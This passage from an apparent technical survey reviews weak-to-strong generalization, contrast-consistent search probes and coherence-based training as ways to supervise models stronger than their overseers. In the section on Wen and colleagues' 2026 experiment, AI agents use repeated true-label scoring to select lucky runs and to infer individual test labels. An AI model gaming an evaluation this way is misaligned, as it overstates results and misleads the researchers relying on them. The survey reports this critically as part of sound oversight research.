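To test the idea, the researchers had a language model with half a billion parameters teach one with eight billion, and varied the share of overlap examples in the training data. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. It came close to that of a student trained on true labels when there were many overlap examples, but could fall below the teacher's when there were very few. In a synthetic test where the researchers controlled the features, most of the gain came from examples with only hard features, as the theory predicts.

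The method for finding overlap examples needs no true labels. It treats examples the teacher labels with low confidence as having only hard features, then finds confidently labelled examples that resemble them. Shin and colleagues used the method to choose between data sources, and on two datasets the students trained this way did better than those trained with random selection. They did not expect the method to help where overlap is rare or detection is noisy.

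The method depends on the teacher having low confidence on examples it cannot label reliably. If the teacher is confidently wrong on some examples, those examples would look easy. Its labels on hard examples would also be consistently wrong instead of nearly random, and enough of these wrong labels may outweigh the overlap examples.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a version of this process in which the models are trained by gradient descent. The teacher is a linear network, and the student has one more layer and a nonlinearity. Each input contains two informative patches and one patch of noise, as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail and some grass. The teacher can use the easy signals, but it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard ones. The proof requires inputs with both easy and hard signals to be common enough, and in particular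 to outnumber those with only hard signals by a sufficient factor.

### What keeps the student from copying

Training pushes the student to agree with the teacher, but a student that agrees completely cannot be better than the teacher. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's error must lie between 15% and 25%. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the loss usually used to train language models. The student's loss can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so close imitation limits how much better or worse than the teacher the student can be.

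The same pattern holds for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will be badly calibrated too. But the limit is loose. With two classes and an average disagreement of 0.01 (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence), the calibration errors of teacher and student can still differ by 10 percentage points. In experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, better teachers produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as the teacher improved. Because these bounds assume almost nothing about the data, they cannot predict whether disagreement will help or hurt.

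Disagreement between student and teacher does guarantee a gain in one setting, which Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur analysed in 2024. The student predicts numbers, training minimises squared error, and the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. If the set contains the true function, the student's squared error is at most the teacher's minus the squared disagreement between them. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 0.25 and the squared disagreement is 0.09, the student's squared error is at most 0.16. Yao and colleagues extended the result to another loss under an added assumption about confidence. If the student can represent the teacher's mistakes exactly, both the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are zero.

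Other theories identify different obstacles to copying the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by the advantage they give the student: more capacity than the teacher, stronger or different regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), or training that stops early. It then considers a student with the same capacity as the teacher, trained to convergence without regularization. When the teacher labels fewer examples than the student has adjustable weights, the student keeps only part of what the teacher learned, which can remove noise along with some of the signal.

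The analysis by Oh and colleagues also shows that early stopping can help when data are abundant. The student can reach almost zero error on new examples while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training it further until it fitted all the labels brought its error back close to the teacher's. When data are scarce, the student uses the noise in individual inputs to memorise the wrong labels. This does little harm above a certain number of examples, but below that number the student generalises badly.

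When to stop training therefore matters, and practitioners would have to decide without true labels. Lang and colleagues used the teacher's labels on held-out reviews to decide. They pointed out that many studies use true labels instead, and that this raises accuracy a lot.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a related result for linear regression. A student whose training is stopped early learns the main patterns in the teacher's predictions and leaves out noise in the many minor patterns. Under suitable conditions, its error is no higher than the teacher's.

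Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much a student can improve on its teacher when both are networks with a fixed random first layer and differ in width. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. This matches a limit on the gain that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025. The best-case result assumes that the target function is particularly simple and that certain random quantities behave as if they were Gaussian. With other target functions or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

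In these models, the teacher's errors come from limited width, limited data or noise, so a student can filter them out. But a false belief that affects a whole topic is a regular pattern, which a capable student might learn early. Early stopping would then preserve the false belief and prevent the student from learning some of the finer distinctions that could have corrected it.

Pretraining could change what the student learns first. The student in Oh and colleagues' analysis starts from random weights, whereas *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used pretrained language models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models a student that uses prior knowledge to decide what to ask the teacher and trains on a transformed version of the answers. On this account, the teacher's labels bring out features that the student already has. Whether those features include one for what is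 true, distinct from what the teacher believes, depends on the pretraining.

### Bias that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They treated a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas, each of which would answer a question differently. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept. The teacher uses the concepts in the right proportions but expresses each imperfectly, while the strong model expresses them well but in the wrong proportions.

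A strong model trained directly on the teacher's answers learns the teacher's flaws along with the right proportions. Mixing in the strong model's own answers brings back some of the wrong proportions. In the paper's regression setting, the result stays biased no matter how many examples there are.

Label refinement, a common alternative, involves showing the strong model some of the teacher's answers and asking it to write better ones, which then serve as training labels. The strong model uses the examples to infer which persona is wanted, but usually remains uncertain. If it gives 90% probability to the right persona, about a tenth of its new answers will come from other personas, and asking it to relabel more questions does not reduce that share.

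Somerstep and colleagues proved that another procedure can reach the right answer with enough data. It separates the concepts in the strong model's outputs and in the teacher's, then matches the two sets. The final model combines the strong model's version of each concept with the teacher's proportions. The researchers described the method as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

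They also tried a simplified version on a toy problem, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona with labels from smaller models. Direct training on those labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. Grouping the strong model's own answers and training on the group closest to the teacher's examples transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

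This is consistent with the theorems based on expansion, since a biased student can still be better than its teacher. The two theories differ on whether the student can fit the teacher's errors. In Lang and colleagues' framework, the student cannot fit them without making additional errors, while in the concept model it can learn them.

The matching step also requires that the teacher's version of each concept be closer to the strong model's version of that concept than to any other. A persona probably meets this requirement, because a small model's imitation of a pirate still sounds more like a pirate than like a lawyer. Truth is less certain to meet it. If the strong model represents both what is true and what people believe, labels from people who share a misconception may be closer to what people believe, and the procedure would then select a human simulator.

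## Theory of training with no labels: what consistency can and cannot pick out

Somerstep and colleagues' matching procedure could at least compare a strong model's concepts with a teacher's answers. Without a teacher, a training objective can only reward relations among the model's own answers, such as not accepting both a statement and its negation. Whether this is enough to find the truth depends on what else satisfies the same relations.

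### Searching a model's activations for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read off what a language model knows even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version. It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises the average over all questions of

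(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The second term alone would allow a probe to give both versions a probability of zero. With both terms, the best constant answer is 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2, so a probe has to tell the versions apart to do better.

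Like other unsupervised probes, CCS does not indicate which side is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues used true labels to decide this in their tests, but also suggested a way to do it without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, the claim that both are true must be false, so whichever side that claim falls on is the false one.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for favouring one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. In one model, putting absurd wrong answers before the question cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly to 83.8%. But correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an odd prompt rather than imitating falsehoods.

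The consistency rule contributed little to these results. A simpler method without this rule, which splits the questions along the direction in which the paired activations differ most, reached 70.1%. CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single pair, far too little data to rule out other directions. Burns, Ye and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature in these models. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as an implicit assumption of CCS. It notes that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, the wording, and that CCS then works only if knowledge is the next most salient.

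### Many features fit equally well

Suppose Alice has an opinion on each of four statements, and the model represents both her opinions and the truth. One probe detects whether a statement is true, and another detects whether Alice agrees with it.

| Statement | True? | Alice agrees? | "True" probe (p⁺, p⁻) | "Alice agrees" probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
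| Smoking causes lung cancer | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| The colour red enrages bulls | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Spiders have six legs | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In every row, each probe's two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero. Both probes therefore have zero loss, although they disagree about smoking and bulls. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and for each one there is a probe with zero loss.

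Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for any number of questions and any way of answering them. Their second theorem covers probes whose loss is above zero, as it always is in practice. If a probe has p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 on some question, subtracting each from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the first term of the loss at 0.01. The second term also stays at 0.01 if it measures closeness to one as well as to zero, a correction that the theorem assumes. The answers to any subset of the questions can be reversed in this way, so for every probe and every possible set of answers, some probe with the same loss gives those answers. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

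The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may not find them. For example, subtracting the averages prevents a linear probe from favouring the "yes" version of every question, which rules out two of the 16 patterns. The pattern that training finds among the rest depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. Farquhar and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to expect that pattern to represent knowledge.

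### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three models of the time, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They first added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods separated the prompts by the added word, as did CCS from many of its 50 random starting points. On a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word, and the simpler methods still found it.

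A "banana" probe can have a low loss even though both versions of a question end in the same word. The probe must give the two versions opposite outputs, so it needs a direction in the activations that is positive for "yes" with "banana" and for "no" with "shed", and negative for the other two combinations. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this direction, because the activations along it already average to zero within the "yes" versions and within the "no" versions. A comment on a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggests that language models do represent such combinations. Truth has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer given matches the correct one.

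The next experiment added the opinion of a character, Alice, to the prompt. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, which was positive or negative at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment, although a probe trained on true labels could still recover the sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, mentioning her opinion once did not have this effect, but repeating it did.

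This result is less decisive than it looks, because with a prompt stating that everyone copies Alice, her verdict is the natural continuation. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matches the one in the answer, without representing anyone's beliefs.

A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion on the text in question. Its examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics, but the simpler methods mostly got the companies right. Farquhar and colleagues reported in the post that an attempt to find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance produced only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. The experiments show clearly that a probe can pick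 up a prominent feature instead of the wanted one. The evidence that probes pick up a character's unstated beliefs is weaker. Later stress tests with misleading features have examined the problem in newer models.

### Adding more rules

Burns, Ye and colleagues had proposed adding further consistency rules, which might exclude more of the unwanted features. For example, joining the four statements in pairs with "and" gives six more, making ten. The negation rule alone allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of answering the ten questions. If a joint statement must also count as true exactly when both of its parts do, only 16 ways remain, so a random feature such as "banana" has a 1 in 64 chance of passing. The new rule also excludes "Alice disagrees", because she disagrees with "cats are mammals and smoking causes lung cancer" but not with "cats are mammals".

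The feature "Alice agrees" satisfies the logical rules if Alice reasons correctly. The 16 features that remain are the same 16 ways of answering the original four questions, because the answer to one question never logically settles another. Logical rules can exclude features that don't behave like beliefs, but consistent false beliefs satisfy them as well as true ones do. This was Farquhar and colleagues' main objection to future methods of this kind. They expected richer rules to exclude trivial distractors, but not a capable model's representations of what other agents believe.

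One reply is that there may be only a few such belief-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. This works only if the list is short and the search finds the feature for the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

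Researchers would also need a way to recognise the right feature on the list. One idea is to test the features on questions that are too hard for people. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on these questions, while one for the model's own knowledge should give a confident answer. This would fail where people are confidently wrong, or if the rival feature represented something other than a person. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a model that simulates an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the question being asked. They said that evidence of a model storing its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge would change their minds. At the time, they estimated a chance of about 70% that consistency-based methods would not directly help alignment, and of over 95% that CCS itself would not.

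### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theory relies on everything a pretrained model has learned about which answers go together, where CCS relies on a single logical rule. They define the coherence of a list of answers by asking how probable the model finds the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

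This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole list. The order of the questions should not affect it, though for real language models that is only approximately true. Internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another, uses a closely related sum in which the model predicts each answer from all the others.

In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. For each food alone, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and each of the two alternatives has 0.35, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. An ideal code describes an outcome of probability P in −log₂ P bits, so this pair takes 1.74 bits and each of the others takes 2.51. Maximising coherence therefore selects the list of answers with the shortest description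 under the model. This favours true answers if they follow from a few general rules while each error needs a separate exception.

The main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner that has N labels and a prior P, meaning a distribution over complete lists of answers. The learner chooses the list that maximises

accuracy on the labels − √[(2 × description length + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Let Q be any distribution over lists, and write L for log₂(1/δ). If L is much larger than the average description length of lists drawn from Q, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy of the chosen list is at least approximately

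A(Q) − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) × (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

A(Q) is the average accuracy of lists drawn from Q, H(Q) measures how varied they are, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P predicts them. (The printed theorem adds H(Q) where its proof subtracts it, but this does not affect the best choice of P.) Only the KL term depends on the prior P. If Q is the source of the correct answers, the best prior is the closest approximation to that source. Qiu and colleagues argue that the best approximation available is a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest sample.

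The theorem compares lower bounds, and Qiu and colleagues caution that a method with the best worst case can still do worse than others on typical problems. The bound is also very loose. If the lists take 100 bits on average and "much larger" means ten times larger, L is 1,000. The second term is then √(2,000/N), and the bound is below zero unless there are more than 2,000 labels.

Label-free training has no labels to put in this objective. Conjecture 5.9 addresses that case by treating the pretraining data as the labels. The rules of probability give

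log P(new | old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new) − log P(old),

where "old" stands for the pretraining data and "new" for the answers to the unlabelled questions. The last term is fixed. Choosing the new answers that are most coherent given the old data therefore favours answers that are simple in themselves and from which one could have predicted the old data. The second of these properties plays the part of accuracy on the labels.

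The conjecture is that maximising coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to optimising the objective with labels, provided that the old and new questions come from a random split of one set and the number of new questions suits the amount of relevant pretraining data. The supporting argument is heuristic and assumes that total training loss is roughly linear in the number of correct answers, and that averages per question stabilise as questions are added.

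In a small test, Qiu and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly answer the same 100 school mathematics problems, using some of its own earlier answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required true labels. When the model relied only on its latest answers, some runs collapsed, so the researchers kept mixing in samples from the original model.

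### When human text is wrong or silent

Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the source that generated the data. For a pretrained model, that source is largely human writing. Agreeing with it is the same as being right when people write the truth, but a perfect approximation of it also reproduces the mistakes they share.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the model need not be fully truthful initially, as long as the true list of answers has a shorter description than the average list drawn from the model. But this condition does not make the true list the most coherent one. Suppose that, for a long set of medical questions, a model assigns 40% probability to the list of answers from an outdated textbook and 35% to the correct list, which follows current evidence. The other 25% is spread evenly over 256 other lists, which take 10 bits each to describe. The average description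 length is then 3.6 bits. The correct list takes 1.5 bits, so it meets the condition, but the textbook list takes 1.3, so maximising coherence selects the textbook list. Adding more questions doesn't help if the new answers are equally predictable from either source.

Labels could correct the choice. Qiu and colleagues derive an accuracy guarantee for a learner that includes labels in its objective. The guarantee depends on the description length of the correct list, and it doesn't ensure any accuracy without labels. In the medical example, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with a 5% chance of failure takes about 1,760 labels drawn at random from the same questions.

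Another of their experiments shows that coherence can favor a particular style. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly re-answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers said they had picked the setup where the effect was clearest, and they measured style, not correctness. But the scientific answers shifted even though three quarters of the questions were scientific, so the most coherent persona need not be the one that suits most of the questions.

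Coherence can sometimes expose a shared mistake. Galileo argued against the belief that heavy objects fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. If the belief were true, the light stone would slow the heavy one, but the pair would also fall faster than either stone alone because it is heavier. A model that detected this contradiction and assigned it low probability would need more bits to describe the false belief. This kind of argument can't expose an error about an isolated fact, such as the date of a battle that every source gets wrong.

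Some evidence also suggests that coherence can reveal errors a judge would miss. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. A 0.6-billion-parameter judge model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities. But the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more than the misleading solutions raised one another's. However, GPT-5 was asked to mislead, and most human text on applied mathematics is right.

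The guarantees offer little assurance on questions that human text doesn't cover. Both the theorem and the conjecture require the labelled questions to resemble the unlabelled ones, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no limit on the possible loss of accuracy when the two have nothing in common. A model may still apply rules it has learned to new cases, such as adding two numbers that nobody has written down together. But for the million-line program that no reviewer can follow, a human simulator's answers could be as coherent as true ones. Pretraining data also contains far more examples of reviewers' conclusions than of verified facts about code that reviewers had misjudged.

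## Experiments with a weak model as teacher

A teacher's labels at least indicate which question the student should answer, which coherence alone cannot do. Whether the student answers it correctly or just predicts the teacher's answer depends on the models and the data. Burns and colleagues ran the first large experiments on this in December 2023. They used models of many sizes with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

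### How much the students recovered

The researchers turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics to school science, into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. They also used chess puzzles, in which the student predicted the first move of the solution. The third task was reward modelling, in which the student predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Developers use reward models to score outputs during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

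The teacher learned from the true labels of one half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. On the language and reward tasks, each label was a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", so the student also learned how sure the teacher was. In chess, each label was the teacher's single most likely move.

| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning on weak labels | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
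| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with the weakest teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but PGR compares a student only with its teacher and its ceiling. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had made them worse. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels, so the knowledge that the weak labels had to bring out was already easy to reach.

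In reward modelling, the true labels were people's preferences, so a PGR of 1 would mean predicting human raters as well as the ceiling model does, including where the raters are wrong. The students fell far short of that, and Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Chains of intermediate models helped in chess and the confidence loss helped on the language tasks, but neither worked in every setting.

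### Learning the teacher's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would become a copy of its teacher. The students in these experiments had limited data and short training, but many still moved toward copying their teachers. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. These students were learning a pattern in the teacher's mistakes, which each new batch of labels reinforced. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, involves memorising particular examples, which usually takes repeated passes.

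To measure how much training too long hurt the student, Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best moment to stop, which they described as cheating. On the language tasks, stopping then gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples. Using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop therefore achieved only about a third of the available gain. In reward modelling, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 0.05.

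Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%. They can agree on correct answers for at most 70% of the questions, so the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 10%, or a third of the questions the teacher gets wrong.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty. A plausible reason is that a large model already represents the correct answer, which matches most of the labels, and would have to learn the mistakes as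 exceptions. If so, the advantage of size depends on how hard the mistakes are for the student to learn, and it could disappear with a teacher whose mistakes are easier to learn.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this dependence directly. They recorded a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them to serve as teacher and student. The teacher used only some of the features, and the student used those plus others, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. When trained on the teacher's labels, the student did little better than the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipping enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels were.

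A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as the original teacher, because training had removed the random noise but kept the systematic errors.

The researchers also fine-tuned full language models on sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real weak model's but with errors they had placed themselves. They put the errors on

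- randomly chosen questions,
- the longest questions,
- the shortest questions,
- questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or
- questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest questions, they overfitted much faster than with a real teacher's labels, presumably because "reverse the answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn. Burns and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to choose errors that produce good results, and that random errors are a poor model of human ones.

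Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a teacher's accuracy is such a poor guide to how well its student will do. The students they analyze learn by linear methods such as ridge regression, and inherit only the parts of a teacher's error that they can represent. In one comparison, two teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but one's student has an error of 3 and the other's has an error of 6. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the largest part of its teacher's error.

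Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student has improved on its teacher. Suppose u, z and v are independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, but the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The student is better than the teacher if the correct answer is 2u + z, and worse if it is 2u + z + v. The unlabelled inputs and both models' predictions are the same in either case, so they cannot be used to tell which is true.

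| Truth | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Dropping v makes the student worse than its teacher in one case and better in the other. The inputs, the teacher's predictions and the student's predictions are the same in both, so only information about the truth can tell the cases apart.

### When copying is easy

Burns and colleagues were concerned that people may be easy to imitate, a problem they call imitation saliency. To test an extreme case, they added the teacher's verdict to every prompt, as a remark that the speaker thinks the answer is correct or incorrect, and then asked for the student's opinion. The student still had the same knowledge of the questions, but it could now match the teacher by copying one word.

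Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks. The students' earlier gains therefore depended on how hard the teacher was to imitate as well as on what the students knew. Predicting what a person would say is harder than copying a word, so these figures don't predict results with human supervisors. But larger models are usually better at predicting human text, so the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may not extend to human teachers.

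### Techniques that did not carry over

Burns and colleagues tried many methods from research on noisy labels and semi-supervised learning, but most helped little or not at all. One was to train only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher labeled most confidently. This helped when the accuracy of the weak labels was around 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%. The teachers' confidence generally matched how often they were right, so misplaced confidence does not explain the failure.

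Generalized cross-entropy, a loss that gives less weight to labels the model finds very unlikely, did not beat the ordinary loss. Four other methods did not help either: averaging the student's weights over training, penalizing large weights more strongly, restricting updates to a small part of the model's capacity, and using a loss for consistency under paraphrase. These were preliminary tests without careful tuning, so the methods may still work, but they don't transfer automatically.

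*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) suggests why filtering is difficult. It found that simply removing wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard questions. Its two-stage method, which improves both the labels and the questions, reached a PGR of up to 1 for some models on mathematics benchmarks.

Other recent filters use information beyond the teacher's stated confidence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to identify questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and uses the strong model's own answers for those questions. This did better than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activations to learn when to trust its labels. This is meant to catch wrong labels that the teacher is confident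 about, which can be especially harmful when the data differ from the teacher's training data.

Wen and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in 2026 with two Qwen models. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, including training on confident labels, to predict which chat replies people prefer. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97.

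Some of the agents' successful methods build on the theory of weak-to-strong training. One, with a PGR of 0.75, selects examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's internal representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's errors as systematic rather than as uniform noise. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies between examples and corrects the labels accordingly.

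Unlike supervisors of superhuman work, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from true labels each time. Some used these scores to choose lucky training runs and to work out the labels of individual test questions. A fairer test is whether the methods work on new data. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They also applied the label-correcting method to preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point gain was within the noise. They attributed this to the base model's weak preferences between pairs of replies, and thought that better ways of eliciting its judgment might help.

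### Making the concept easier to find

If students succeed because they already represent the wanted concept, making it more salient should help them. Burns and colleagues tested this in reward modelling. Before training the student on weak labels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations and both candidate replies, without indicating which reply people had preferred. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also used true labels to decide when to stop training, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4.

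*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) interprets this result in terms of simplicity. A student can correct its teacher if the student's prior knowledge makes the right concept a simpler explanation of the labels than the teacher's misunderstanding. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so generative fine-tuning may also have shown the student what good replies look like.

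Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to read from its activations. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the probes averaged 78%, though training them still required true labels.

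Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform its weaker teacher. They took 471 versions of two models with about seven billion parameters, saved at successive stages of pretraining, and trained each on labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher. The task was to judge how helpful or harmless replies were. Students from the earliest stages failed to beat their teachers. Students from later stages did, and the improvement then levelled off.

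A student's accuracy closely tracked how well a linear probe could recover the true labels from the same saved version of the model. For one model and dataset, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the students were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen model. The students also improved with pretraining while the teacher stayed the same, which is stronger evidence that weak labels bring out existing knowledge.

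### Knowledge that pretraining did not spell out

Burns and colleagues used image recognition to avoid pretraining leakage, their term for human answers in the pretraining data. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear classifiers trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. Their input features came from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

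| Model providing the student's features | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students were more accurate than their teacher, which mislabeled more than 40% of the photographs, even though DINO pretraining used no category labels. Weak labels can therefore bring out a model's knowledge even when its pretraining data didn't include the answers. But the categories were mostly visible objects, and pictures of the same object tend to look alike, so the data probably came close to satisfying the cluster assumption. That assumption may not hold for questions such as whether a program is safe. The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap.

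### Teachers with a known bias

In a later version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggested having people label examples in fields outside their expertise, which would test human errors directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives reasons to expect a student to learn such errors. It argues that the conditions under which people rate replies can push their preferences in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters working in the same conditions may share the bias. The paper bases this on an argument about how reward models learn and reports no experiment with human raters.

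Researchers have also built particular biases into the training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on misleading associations, such as recognising cows by the pasture behind them. Atypical examples, such as cows in a desert, form the minority group. In their theory, a student given enough weak labels always beats its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

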